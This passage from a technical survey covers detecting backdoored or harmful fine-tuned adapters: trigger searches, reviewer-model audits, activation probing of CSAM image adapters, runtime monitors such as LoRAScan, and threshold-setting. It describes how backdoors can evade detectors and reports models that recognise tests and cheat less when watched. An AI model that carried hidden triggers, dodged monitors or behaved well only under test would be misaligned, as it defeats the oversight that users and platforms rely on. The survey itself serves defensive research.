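Lelle also tried a longer trigger made of ordinary English words, which imitated an administrator's authorization. With 25 poisoned examples, it worked 79% of the time on average. Replacing one word made little difference, but unrelated phrases, including RFC citations, almost never worked. The adapters seem to rely on a combination of several words instead of just one.

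The outlier gap could not detect this backdoor without phrases that resembled the trigger. The three poisoned adapters had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, compared with 0.029 for a clean adapter. The mean attack rate did slightly better, at 0.008 to 0.019 for the poisoned adapters and 0.004 for the clean one. These differences are too small for a dependable check.

A tester can also search for triggers instead of using a fixed list. Lelle adapted Neural Cleanse, a method that looks for inputs that push a model toward a chosen answer. The adapted version tries 64 random phrases of six tokens each, then improves the best ones by changing one token at a time. It perfectly separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones.

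Lelle describes this as an easy test with full-strength backdoors. But the poisoned adapters were trained on only 15 poisoned examples, and elsewhere in the paper a trigger trained on that many worked only 31% of the time. If the backdoors were that weak, the result is more promising than Lelle suggests. The test still covered only six adapters, and the search was given the answer the attacker wanted.

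### Comparing a model with its stated purpose

Some changes are harmful only if nobody asked for them. A company that moves to a new web domain might order a customized model that writes the new address into its code. If a supplier secretly made the same kind of change, the code could send the company's data to a stranger.

Bulut therefore gave a reviewer, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, a brief stating in a few sentences what the customized model should do. The reviewer also received six example tasks with correct answers and one page of evidence about the customized model. It estimated the probability that the customized model did something security-relevant that the brief did not cover. An estimate above 50% counted as a flag.

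The customized models were versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small open-weight model, trained to write code for web requests. In the main backdoor, a secret project name in the prompt made the model replace ".test" at the end of a web host's name with ".invalid". Nobody can register a domain with either ending, so the experiment was safe. Bulut trained 1,424 full fine-tunes and 96 LoRA adapters, most of them harmless. The results exclude any that did not learn the intended behavior.

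The evidence page came in two versions. One listed the tokens that the weight change promoted most. The other compared the outputs of the base model and the customized model. A script fed both models the six tasks with their correct answers and, at each point in an answer, compared the probabilities they gave to every possible next token. It recorded tokens that the customized model made at least twice as likely, and kept those that appeared at the same kind of place in at least three tasks. This took 12 passes through the models, and neither model had to generate any text.

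The table shows how many models the reviewer flagged from each kind of page:

| | Weight summary | Output comparison |
|---|---:|---:|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The difference in detection between the two pages is clearly not due to chance for LoRA adapters, but it could be for full fine-tunes (p = 0.07).

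The output comparison succeeded without the trigger because the backdoor slightly changed the probabilities even when it was inactive. Suppose the base model gives "invalid" a probability of 0.01% at the end of a host name, and the backdoored model gives it 0.1%. Both models will almost always write "test", so their answers look the same, but "invalid" is ten times more likely in the backdoored model. The pair "test" and "invalid" was the top entry on 45 of the 47 pages for backdoored full fine-tunes.

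A test that uses probabilities can therefore detect a backdoor with inputs less closely related to it than a test that checks only the answers could. The inputs still had to be related to the backdoor in another way, because the tasks involved host names, which the hidden rule changed.

### How the reviewer used the brief

Bulut tested the effect of the brief by giving the reviewer the same weight summaries with different briefs. The reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47 backdoored models when the brief allowed exactly the redirect that the model had learned, but flagged 42 when it allowed a redirect to a different domain. The reviewer also flagged none of 16 models with a harmless hidden rule, such as renaming a variable.

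In another control, the reviewer flagged none of the 47 summaries after Bulut removed the lines that showed the backdoor. When Bulut instead removed the same number of other lines, the reviewer still flagged 41. The reviewer was evidently responding to the evidence of the backdoor and not to a general oddity of the summaries.

Using the weight summaries, a simple script that looked for new words in host names and paths also caught 40 of the 47 backdoored models, but it flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. In the main comparison, which also covered other briefs, the reviewer's advantage over this script was not statistically significant. The language model seems to have helped more with the output comparisons of LoRA adapters, where a one-line script caught 25 of 48, though a lower threshold might have narrowed that gap.

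The brief has to come from someone trustworthy. A company that orders a customized model can write its own brief, but a hub has only the uploader's description. A dishonest uploader could describe a harmful change as a feature, and a reviewer who trusted the description would accept it. Comparing an adapter with its description could still reveal changes the uploader didn't mention.

### Why the weight summary failed on LoRA adapters

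A language model stores a vector for every token. To choose the next token, it scores each one by how closely its vector matches the model's internal state. If the token vectors are the rows of a matrix E, adding a vector v to the internal state changes the scores by Ev, apart from some rescaling. Bulut used this to translate weight changes into words.

The more informative table in the weight summary covers the MLP in the model's last layer. For each of 115 tokens in the example answers, the script feeds the token's vector e into this MLP before and after fine-tuning and computes

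s = E (MLP_after(e) − MLP_before(e)).

The tokens with the highest values in s are the ones the fine-tuning promotes at that point. For example, in one backdoored full fine-tune, the line for "test" lists "invalid" first, followed by other spellings of "invalid".

The LoRA adapters in the experiment changed only attention projections, so the last MLP was the same before and after. The difference was therefore zero for every token, and the table was empty.

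The summary also has a table of the strongest output directions of the weight changes in every layer, including those to attention. The table listed a form of "invalid" for only 7 of the 48 backdoored adapters, and the reviewer flagged none of those 7. The table may miss the word because later layers transform what an attention projection writes, so the projection's output direction might not resemble the word the model produces. The output comparison avoids this problem because it measures the combined effect of all the layers.

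Bulut did not test any adapters that change MLPs. Many adapters change them too, including Lelle's, and would put entries in the empty table. The result of 0 out of 48 therefore does not show that backdoors in adapters are undetectable from the weights.

### What the small model and single backdoor leave open

The 41 detections are weaker evidence than 41 detections of unrelated backdoors would be, because all 48 backdoored adapters had the same kind of backdoor in the same small model and came from only eight random seeds. Even if the 48 clean adapters were fully independent, one false alarm among them would be compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate of about 9.5%.

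A small follow-up used Gemma 3 1B, which is about four times as large. The reviewer used the weight summaries to flag all 9 backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones. These were full fine-tunes, so the follow-up doesn't show how well the output comparison works on adapters for larger models.

The type of backdoor made a large difference to the weight summary, which Bulut had designed with the main redirect in mind. On other full fine-tunes, the reviewer flagged:

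- 14 of 16 that redirected requests to another new domain
- 11 of 16 that used a look-alike domain
- 6 of 15 that sent an extra request
- none of 12 that changed one character of the host name
- 2 of 16 with harmful rules that another language model had proposed

Bulut gives results for the output comparison only on the main redirect. The comparison might do better than the weight summary on some other cases, since it does not depend on one part of the model, but it could still miss a rule that its example tasks do not cover. For example, six tasks about web requests would be unlikely to reveal a backdoor that changes medical advice.

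The instructions also helped the reviewer. They defined a security-relevant change partly by where the code sends its requests, and the brief said the model should not change this. A screener who did not know what to look for would have to write a vaguer brief, and the reviewer might then miss the evidence. The choice of reviewer also matters. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on the weight summaries, but a smaller open-weight model flagged none of the 47 backdoored models.

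Bulut did not test an adaptive attacker. Someone who knew about the output comparison could try to train an adapter whose probabilities stay close to the base model's unless the trigger is present. Nobody has measured how hard that would be, or how much this training would weaken the backdoor.

### Models that recognize tests

A behavioral test is reliable only if the model behaves the same way in the test as in ordinary use. This is doubtful for the most capable models, because they can often tell the difference. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish test transcripts from real conversations, and they did so with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

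Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results do not show how often a model considers unprompted whether it is being tested. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions. Searching a model's answers for remarks about being tested would miss most such cases.

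The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling an AI agent it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted the results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted them in opposite directions.

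A newer model may be more sensitive to signs that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment that tempted Anthropic's Claude models to cheat on a task. Adding a sentence that described the environment as a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment.

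These studies examined general-purpose models, not third-party adapters. A small adapter that labels messages probably cannot detect whether it is being tested. But an adapter for a capable model can draw on whatever that model has learned about tests, and an attacker could train it to do so. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. For a screener, this behavior amounts to a backdoor triggered by any sign of real use.

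Comparing the adapted model with its base model helps only partly. If both recognize the test and react to it in the same way, the comparison still measures the adapter's effect. But if the adapter makes the model behave well only in tests, the comparison will make the adapter look safe.

Standard benchmarks are a poor way to catch such an adapter. On some of the benchmarks Li and colleagues examined, three leading models identified the transcripts as tests more than 83% of the time on average. A company could instead test an adapter on requests from its own users, with their permission, which would look much more like real use. It could also keep checking the adapter after deployment. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI describes monitoring its own models during deployment, in addition to using fixed tests and adversarial audits.

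Unrealistic tests can also make a model look worse than it is. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations, and the gap was largest for models that most often misjudged what a test was for. A service that relies on such tests could reject harmless adapters as well as approve harmful ones.

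## Checks on the model's internal activations

Two models can give the same answer while processing the input differently. Their activations, the numbers they compute on the way to an answer, can reveal a change that the answers do not show. To read the activations, a screener has to run the adapter with its base model but does not need the training data.

A hub can use activations to judge an adapter before releasing it. Gaussian probing does this for image adapters, and in its main test identified all 126 adapters made to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A service that runs an adapter can also check each request and block suspicious ones. LoRAScan, which does this, rejected 98.49% of inputs containing a backdoor's trigger.

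### Probing an image adapter with random noise

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, start an image generator from random noise as usual but leave out the prompt. They load the adapter into its base model, feed in many samples of noise, and let the model run for 30 steps. At each step they record the activations of chosen layers, such as the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then average over all m noise samples and all T steps:

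Φ = (1 / mT) Σⱼ Σₜ Hⱼₜ

Here Hⱼₜ is the list of activations for noise sample j at step t. For a given base model, Φ has the same length regardless of the adapter's rank. A linear classifier trained on labeled adapters sorts new ones into ordinary, adult sexual and CSAM.

The method rests on an approximation. If an update ΔW is small, it shifts the activations by about

H(ΔW) − H(0) ≈ J ΔW,

where ΔW is written as one long list and J measures how sensitive the activations are to each weight. Parts of the update that hardly affect the computation almost disappear from the result. The classifier therefore works with what the adapter does to the model, and not with every detail of the file.

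The researchers never decode the result into a visible picture. But 30 steps can leave compressed data that a decoder could turn into one, so a hub would want legal advice on whether that data counts as an image. They also decided against searching for the noise that best separates the classes, because the search might find inputs that produce CSAM, and a court might see the search as intent to generate it.

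### Results on real CSAM adapters

Africa and colleagues had only harmless adapters to test. Suriyakumar's team, which included the child-safety organization Thorn, had access through authorized organizations to 18 real CSAM adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev. The ordinary and adult adapters came from Civitai.

The classifier identified every CSAM adapter when the researchers left that adapter out of the training data. It wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary adapters on the first two models and 4.21% on FLUX. It also flagged roughly 2% to 4% of the adult adapters, but Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect some of those were trained on CSAM.

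This is the best evidence so far that a hub could find such adapters without generating images, though the samples are small. With no misses among 18 adapters, the true detection rate could still be as low as 85% at 95% confidence. For the 74 FLUX adapters, the lower limit is 96%. The CSAM adapters also came from a different source than the others, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell the sources apart. The paper warns against reading the results as near-perfect detection in real use.

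FLUX matters most to a hub because it was the most common model family in the survey by Africa and colleagues. A false positive rate of 4.21% would mean 421 false alarms for every 10,000 ordinary adapters. Because of security and computing limits, the team could use only 4 noise samples per FLUX adapter, compared with 512 for the other models. More samples might reduce the errors, but nobody has tested this on the CSAM adapters.

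Probing can also miss changes outside the layers it reads. Some adapters modify only the text encoder, and readings from the middle block miss these entirely. In a test with adult adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, reading both the text encoder and the middle block raised the detection rate by 28 percentage points over reading only the better of the two. This could matter often, since Africa and colleagues found that 49.5% of the adapters with detailed training records modified the text encoder, although many of those probably changed other parts too.

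The probe uses no prompt, so it may also miss an adapter that draws its subject only when the prompt contains a secret word, although the weights contain the subject with or without that word.

### Probing compared with singular vectors

Africa and colleagues ran Gaussian probing on their own harmless adapters, including the 957-adapter benchmark, and compared it with their method of reading each update's leading left singular vector. The table shows the AUROCs:

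| Task | Singular vectors | Gaussian probing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Seven subject categories (957 adapters) | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| Apparent age | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Animal genus | 0.987 | 0.860 |

Probing did slightly better on the full benchmark, mainly because of its results on birds, scenes and textures, but the singular vectors did better on age, which is the more relevant test for child safety. The comparison may underestimate probing because it used only the middle block, and Suriyakumar and colleagues got better results by combining several layers.

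Using both methods improves accuracy because they make different mistakes. On 860 adapters measured both ways, average accuracy across the categories was 74.3% for the singular vectors and 81.6% for probing. Combining the two raised average accuracy to between 88% and 90%, with an AUROC of up to 0.995. One successful combination used the prediction of whichever classifier had the higher confidence for each adapter.

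The two methods differ much more in computation than in accuracy. In the comparison, probing used 1,024 noise samples and 30 steps, or 30,720 runs of the image model for each adapter. That is about as much work as generating 1,000 pictures without decoding them. Screening all 63,288 adapters in the survey this way would take about 1.9 billion runs on graphics processors, while the singular-vector method takes only some linear algebra on an ordinary CPU. With 4 samples, as in the FLUX test, probing takes 120 runs per adapter.

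Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that probing is harder to fool than a classifier that uses the weights. On Civitai, adult SDXL adapters tended to have higher ranks and learning rates than ordinary ones, so a classifier could use the size of the update as a shortcut. When the researchers rescaled every layer's update to the same size, the AUROC of a classifier based on compressed raw weights fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while that of probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943.

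This is an advantage over raw weights but not over singular vectors, whose directions do not change when someone rescales an update. Suriyakumar and colleagues say that the rescaling preserved the adapters' behavior, which is doubtful because changing the size of an update changes how strongly it acts. They tested no other attempts to evade the method.

### Activation differences on unrelated text

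With language models, a tester can run the base model and the customized model on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as stating false facts or giving risky financial advice. They used 10,000 pieces of web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in the model's middle layer:

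δⱼ = average of (activations of the customized model − activations of the base model) at token j.

Changes that depend on the particular text tend to cancel out in the average. A shift that the fine-tuning causes on every text remains.

The average, δ, is a list of numbers, so the researchers needed a way to interpret it. One technique inserts δ into a model as it processes a simple repetition exercise and records which tokens the model predicts next. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top tokens included "Culinary". Another technique, called steering, adds a multiple of δ to the customized model's activations while it generates text. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about cat coffee.

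That example is encouraging because reading the training data would not have helped. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent had the most trouble with this kind of training. But Minder and colleagues tested just one such model, and its hidden preference was harmless.

To measure how useful the differences are, the team gave the activation results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also ask both models five questions. This agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that lacked the activation results but could ask 50 questions.

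The agent described what a model had learned, but someone would still have to decide whether that was harmful, so these percentages are not detection rates for harmful adapters. Ordinary specialist training also leaves traces. *The Illusion of Expertise* (2026) compared 12 pairs of base and fine-tuned models that process both images and text, and found a clear trace in every pair. A hub that flagged any visible difference would therefore flag many harmless adapters.

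### When the trace fades

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always favoring baking-related text. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along δ with the base model's values. The models then predicted their fine-tuning data less well, and two of the three models predicted unrelated text better.

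Mixing in other data should therefore weaken the trace, and it did. The researchers added ordinary web text to 40,000 training documents about a false fact, and even 4,000 additional texts made the trace much weaker. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the score for naming the broad topic and little else. The models also learned the false facts less well, but for two of the three the loss was fairly small.

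The trace fades more slowly from the model's outputs. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that the base and customized models gave to every possible next token at 30 positions in each of 1,000 unrelated texts. They then counted which tokens the fine-tuning raised most often. This method found more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every mixture they tried, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. Activations can reveal more than a model's written answers, but averaging them may hide small changes that the full list of output scores shows.

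Real training data can be far more diluted than this. In the mixed dataset that Egler and colleagues audited, ordinary examples outnumbered harmful ones by 99 to 1. Broad training is also hard to detect. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of general chat training, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how easily a test model's internals can be interpreted depends strongly on its training method. Success on narrowly trained test models may therefore be a poor guide to performance on adapters with varied training data.

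Backdoors pose a further problem because they may have no effect on ordinary text. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested several methods on five backdoors, including one that made a model bring up whales. They ranked tokens by how strongly each method pointed to them, then checked where a word describing the backdoor ranked. On the unmodified backdoors, comparing output scores worked as well as any other method. But when the researchers also trained the models to match the base model on prompts without the trigger, the relevant words fell far down the rankings from both activation differences and output scores.

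A method that used the weights was mostly unaffected. It estimated how the later layers would transform the strongest output directions of each weight change, which Bulut's weight summary did not do. A relevant word was among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. Other modifications hid backdoors from this method but not from the other two, so Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that no single method resists both kinds of evasion.

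The researchers knew which word to look for, so the rankings are not detection rates. Most of the models were full fine-tunes. The exception was a LoRA version of a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. Words about refusal seemed to reveal this backdoor, but comparison with a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers showed that they were not evidence of it.

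### Monitoring an adapter in use

Even if a backdoor leaves no trace on ordinary text, a service can look for it when someone sends the trigger. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a monitor that measures how closely the activations on each input align with the leading singular vectors of the weight changes, then compares the result with the range seen on harmless inputs. For example, if the similarity always stayed between −0.1 and 0.2 on harmless inputs, a value of 0.6 would raise an alert. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that this monitor stopped up to 100% of requests containing the trigger in earlier tests, with a false positive rate below 1%.

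*LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed specifically for adapters. For every token in the prompt, the monitor measures the size of the r numbers that A passes to B at selected insertion points. An insertion point is a place where the adapter attaches an update to one of the model's matrices.

The idea is that a trigger produces a large value at one or a few tokens. If M is the largest value in the prompt and ā is the average, the spike score at an insertion point is

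s = M ln(1 + M/ā).

Suppose a prompt has ten tokens. If each has a value of 1, the score is 0.69. If one token's value rises to 6, the average becomes 1.5 and the score is 9.66. If all ten values rise to 6, the score is only 4.16, because no token is above the average.

LoRAScan prepares for a new adapter by calculating the spike scores on 40 clean prompts at every insertion point. It keeps the 5% of points where the scores vary least, which would be about ten for an adapter with 196 insertion points. A trigger should be easier to notice at these points because ordinary prompts cause little variation there.

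For each new input, LoRAScan takes the score at each selected point, subtracts that point's average on the clean prompts and divides by its standard deviation. It then averages the results. The input is rejected if this average exceeds

threshold = median + 4.45 × MAD,

where the median comes from the clean prompts and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is their typical distance from it. With a median of 0 and a MAD of 0.5, the threshold would be about 2.2. The model answers accepted inputs as usual, since LoRAScan does not change the adapter.

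### How well LoRAScan works

Obidov and colleagues tested LoRAScan on 75 backdoored adapters for five language models. The adapters came from an existing benchmark and covered five attacks:

- BadNets, which uses a word as the trigger
- VPI and Sleeper, which use phrases
- CTBA, which requires several pieces of text in a certain order
- MTBA, which gives one adapter several triggers that each work separately

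LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of 12,475 inputs with a trigger and wrongly rejected 3.41% of 12,475 clean inputs. The results varied with what the backdoor did. These are averages over the five models:

| Effect of the backdoor | Triggered inputs rejected | Clean inputs rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Complies with harmful requests | 97.4% | 1.0% |
| Adds negative remarks | 98.1% | 4.8% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 99.5% | 3.2% |

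Choosing the right insertion points made a large difference. LoRAScan rejected 81.24% of triggered inputs with all of them and 54.94% with a random 5%. On the researchers' hardware, LoRAScan took about 12 seconds to prepare for an adapter and about 30 milliseconds to check an input.

The threshold was meant to reject only about 0.1% of clean inputs, assuming their scores followed a normal distribution. The actual rate was over 20 times that, perhaps because 40 prompts are too few or because the test inputs differed from them. If one request in 10,000 contained a trigger, LoRAScan would reject almost 350 clean requests for each triggered one it caught. However, each false alarm blocks only one answer, and the adapter remains usable.

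All 75 adapters had a backdoor, so the error rate on harmless adapters is unknown. The triggers were all specific words or phrases, whereas a backdoor that responds to a broad topic might spread its effect over many tokens and produce no clear spike. Obidov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train an adapter to produce smaller spikes, but the benchmark included no adapters designed to evade LoRAScan.

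LoRAScan does not restore missing safeguards. Without a trigger, the DeepSeek adapters in the test complied with 24.65% of harmful requests whether or not LoRAScan was running. An adapter that openly removes refusals needs no trigger, so a monitor that looks for unusual inputs has no basis for rejecting any particular request.

### Who can run these checks

A hub can run Gaussian probing or compare activations once, before it publishes an adapter, and if it rejects the adapter, no one can download it there. LoRAScan has to run on every input the adapter receives, and it needs access to the activations, so only whoever runs the model can use it. A customer of a hosted model sees only the answers and has to rely on the service to run the check.

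As with other monitoring, the platform's protection ends once someone downloads the adapter. A company that runs a downloaded copy can install LoRAScan to protect itself from a backdoor that a stranger planted. But a person who downloaded an adapter because it produces illegal images has no reason to install a monitor, and the hub cannot make them.

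## Combining the checks and setting thresholds

Each check described so far misses some kinds of harmful adapter, so a platform that wants broad coverage has to use several. It can limit the work by running quick checks on every adapter and slower ones only on adapters that look suspicious. Every check also produces false alarms, so if harmful adapters are rare, most of the adapters a platform flags may be harmless.

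### Which checks to run first

A sensible order starts with checks that need only the uploaded files and ends with those that need people or a running model. Some of these steps are documented practice, and others are research proposals:

| Step | What the platform needs | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| File and metadata checks | The uploaded files | Very low | Practice at Hugging Face; format checks at Together AI and Fireworks AI |
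| Weight analysis | The adapter, and a detector calibrated for its base model | Very low after calibration | Proposal |
| Short behavioral tests | The adapter and its base model | Low to moderate | Fixed safety tests are practice at OpenAI and Microsoft; searches for hidden triggers are a proposal |
| Full audit by an agent | The same, and preferably the training data | About $1 or more | Proposal for customers' models |
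| Human review | Trained staff | High | Practice at Hugging Face, often after a user's report |
| Monitoring in use | Control of the running model | Continuous | Some services reserve the right to do it; monitoring activations is a proposal |

None of these companies documents the whole sequence. A hosted fine-tuning service can also filter the training data before these checks, as OpenAI and Microsoft do.

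Running a weight check before auditing can save a lot of money. Suppose a service has 100,000 adapters, 100 of them harmful. Egler and colleagues paid about $1 for a simple audit, so auditing every adapter would cost at least $100,000. Now suppose the service first runs a weight check that flags 90% of the harmful adapters and 5% of the harmless ones (both rates are invented). It would then audit only 5,085 adapters, for about $5,100.

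But the ten harmful adapters that the weight check cleared would never reach the audit. An early check should therefore have a low threshold, since later checks can correct its false alarms but not its misses. It should also clear adapters only of the harm it can detect. A low score from a spectral backdoor detector, for example, is no reason to skip a short test of refusals.

In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a checkpoint that every downloaded model or adapter must pass before a company uses it. The checkpoint can allow, quarantine or block each one. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code. The checkpoint quarantines it and records what is missing, so that a person can ask for a safer format or proof of origin. If the model then tries to contact an outside server when the company loads it in an isolated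 environment, the checkpoint blocks the model.

Quarantine is useful because much of the evidence about adapters is too weak to justify a permanent decision. But Tan and colleagues' paper is a plan without results. They propose to measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule, so a checkpoint that quarantined everything would score perfectly. They also plan to count false alarms on harmless files, which would expose this problem. They acknowledge that scanning files cannot rule out a backdoor.

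### How many flags would be right

Suppose the service skips the weight check and audits all 100,000 adapters. With all its tools, the agent built by Egler and colleagues detected 56.2% of harmful fine-tuning jobs at a false positive rate of 1%. At those rates the service would flag

- 100 × 0.562 ≈ 56 harmful adapters
- 99,900 × 0.01 = 999 harmless adapters.

If 100 of 100,000 adapters are harmful, a screen that catches 56 of them and has a 1% false positive rate would flag 1,055 adapters. Only about 5% of those flags would be right, and 44 harmful adapters would pass. Most of the flags would be wrong because there are 999 harmless adapters for every harmful one, so even a 1% false positive rate produces 999 false flags.

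In general, if a share π of adapters is harmful, the detection rate is d and the false positive rate is f, the share of flags that are right is

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The result depends heavily on the share of adapters assumed to be harmful in this example. If 1 adapter in 100 were harmful, 36% of the flags would be correct. If the share were 1 in 45,000, as Düzgün found for malicious GGUF repositories, the service would get roughly one correct flag and 1,000 false alarms. Harms such as deepfake adapters are much more common on some hubs, so a platform should do this calculation separately for each kind of harm.

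The error rates may not apply to a hub either, because they come from a study of hosted jobs in which the agent could read the training data.

### Adding a second check

A second check can remove most of the false alarms, but only if it does not repeat the first check's mistakes. Suppose it also detects 56.2% of harmful adapters and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first check's. Of the 56 harmful and 999 harmless adapters that the first check flagged, the second will flag about 32 harmful and 10 harmless ones, so 76% of the adapters flagged by both checks are harmful.

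Now suppose the checks share many of their errors. The second check has the same overall error rates, but it flags half of the harmless adapters that the first one flagged, along with 90% of the harmful ones. The table shows what happens if the service acts only when both checks flag an adapter, or when either does:

| Rule | Errors | Harmful adapters flagged | Harmless adapters flagged | Flags that are right |
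|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both checks | Independent | 32 | 10 | 76% |
| Both checks | Shared | 51 | 500 | 9% |
| Either check | Independent | 81 | 1,988 | 4% |
| Either check | Shared | 62 | 1,499 | 4% |

When the two checks tend to err on the same adapters, requiring both flags no longer removes most of the false alarms, and accepting either flag catches only 6 more harmful adapters than the first check alone, instead of 25.

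The reason is easier to see with odds. Before any check, the odds that an adapter is harmful are 1 to 999. A flag is 56.2 times as likely for a harmful adapter as for a harmless one, so it multiplies the odds by 56.2 and raises the probability of harm to about 5%. An independent second flag multiplies the odds by 56.2 again, raising the probability to 76%. In the example with shared errors, among adapters the first check has flagged, a second flag is only 90/50 = 1.8 times as likely for a harmful adapter as for a harmless one, so it adds very little.

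The checks have to be independent among harmful adapters and among harmless ones separately, which is unlikely when they use the same evidence. For example, two detectors that look for concentrated singular values will tend to flag the same harmless adapter with one narrow behavior, and two agents that read the same innocent-looking dataset will tend to miss the same attack.

The repeated audits by Egler and colleagues roughly show the size of this effect. A single audit with access to the data and the models detected 20.3% of harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate. If ten such audits made independent errors, flagging jobs that at least two of them flagged would catch 63% of harmful jobs at a 0.4% false positive rate. In the experiment, a final agent that reviewed ten audits caught 50.7% at a 1% false positive rate. This agent did more than count flags, so the comparison is not exact. But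 repetition mainly corrects random errors, and an attack that leaves no visible sign in the data is hard to detect in each of the ten audits.

Combining checks is more likely to help when they use different evidence. Africa and colleagues classified image adapters more accurately by combining singular vectors with activations than by using either alone. A platform can look for shared errors by running both checks on the same labeled adapters. Among 1,000 harmless adapters, each check in the example would wrongly flag about ten. If their errors were independent, both checks would wrongly flag the same adapter in only 0.1 cases on average, so even two such cases would be strong evidence that the errors are related.

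### Choosing a threshold

Lowering a threshold catches more harmful adapters, but each additional one may cost more false alarms than the last. The table applies the results for the agent with all its tools to the same 100,000 adapters:

| False positive rate | Harmful adapters flagged | Harmless adapters flagged | Extra false alarms per extra harmful adapter |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 6 | 0 | |
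| 1% | 56 | 999 | 20 |
| 5% | 60 | 4,995 | about 1,000 |

Moving from the first threshold to the second makes sense if missing a harmful adapter is more than 20 times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one. Moving to the third makes sense only if a miss is about 1,000 times as bad. These figures are rough because they rest on only 100 audits of harmless jobs.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the platform responds. Sending an adapter to a reviewer takes staff time. At half an hour each, the 1,055 flags would take about 530 hours to review. Blocking an adapter wastes the customer's work and the money spent on training, which Microsoft covers itself when a job fails its safety evaluation. Wrongly reporting somebody to the police for an adapter that depicts children would be far worse than either.

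How serious a miss is also depends on whether the platform can disable the adapter later. A service that keeps the weights on its own machines can shut down a harmful adapter after monitoring reveals the problem, but a hub cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The hub therefore has more reason to hold a suspicious adapter before publication, even though it often has less evidence.

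Different actions warrant different thresholds. A moderately suspicious score could lead to another automatic test, a higher one to quarantine and human review, and only strong evidence to removal or a report. Egler and colleagues prioritized detection at low false positive rates because they did not want to block legitimate customers. That is right for an automatic ban, but too cautious for choosing which jobs to audit again.

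Repeated submissions weaken any threshold. If every attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, someone who submitted five harmful adapters would have a 94% chance of getting at least one through. A service should therefore consider an account's earlier failures. Honest customers may also fail several times, so repeated failures are better grounds for a closer look than for an automatic ban.

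### Composite risk scores

A platform could combine the results of its checks into one score instead of giving each check its own threshold. Phan and Nguyen Ngoc (2026) propose a composite risk score for LoRA adapters that puts measurements of supply-chain security, the weights, behavior in tests and observations after deployment on a common scale, then combines them. In their experiment, the score clearly separated harmless adapters from backdoored ones that did their ordinary tasks about equally well. Behavioral tests and weight analysis contributed the most useful information.

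A composite score is convenient for deciding what to review first, one of its proposed uses, but it is less suitable for approving adapters because an average can hide one very bad result. Suppose the four parts count equally. An adapter that complies with every harmful request might score 1 for behavior and 0.1 on each of the other parts, averaging about 0.33. An adapter that looks slightly odd in every respect, with 0.4 on each part, would rank as more dangerous. A platform can avoid this by quarantining any adapter with a single severe result, whatever its average.

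New adapters also have no usage history. Counting this missing history as zero risk would make an unknown adapter look safer than one the platform has monitored for months.

Security companies are also starting to combine checks. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presents a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment.

### Why a verdict expires

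A test result applies only to the model that the platform tested, and users often run something else. They may load two adapters at once, change an adapter's strength, merge it into the base model, compress the result or use a different base model. With two adapters, the weight matrix becomes

W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are the strengths the user has chosen. The updates simply add up within each matrix, but a model's layers do not respond in proportion to their inputs, so its behavior is not the sum of what each adapter does separately. Researchers have shown that adapters that are harmless alone can be harmful together.

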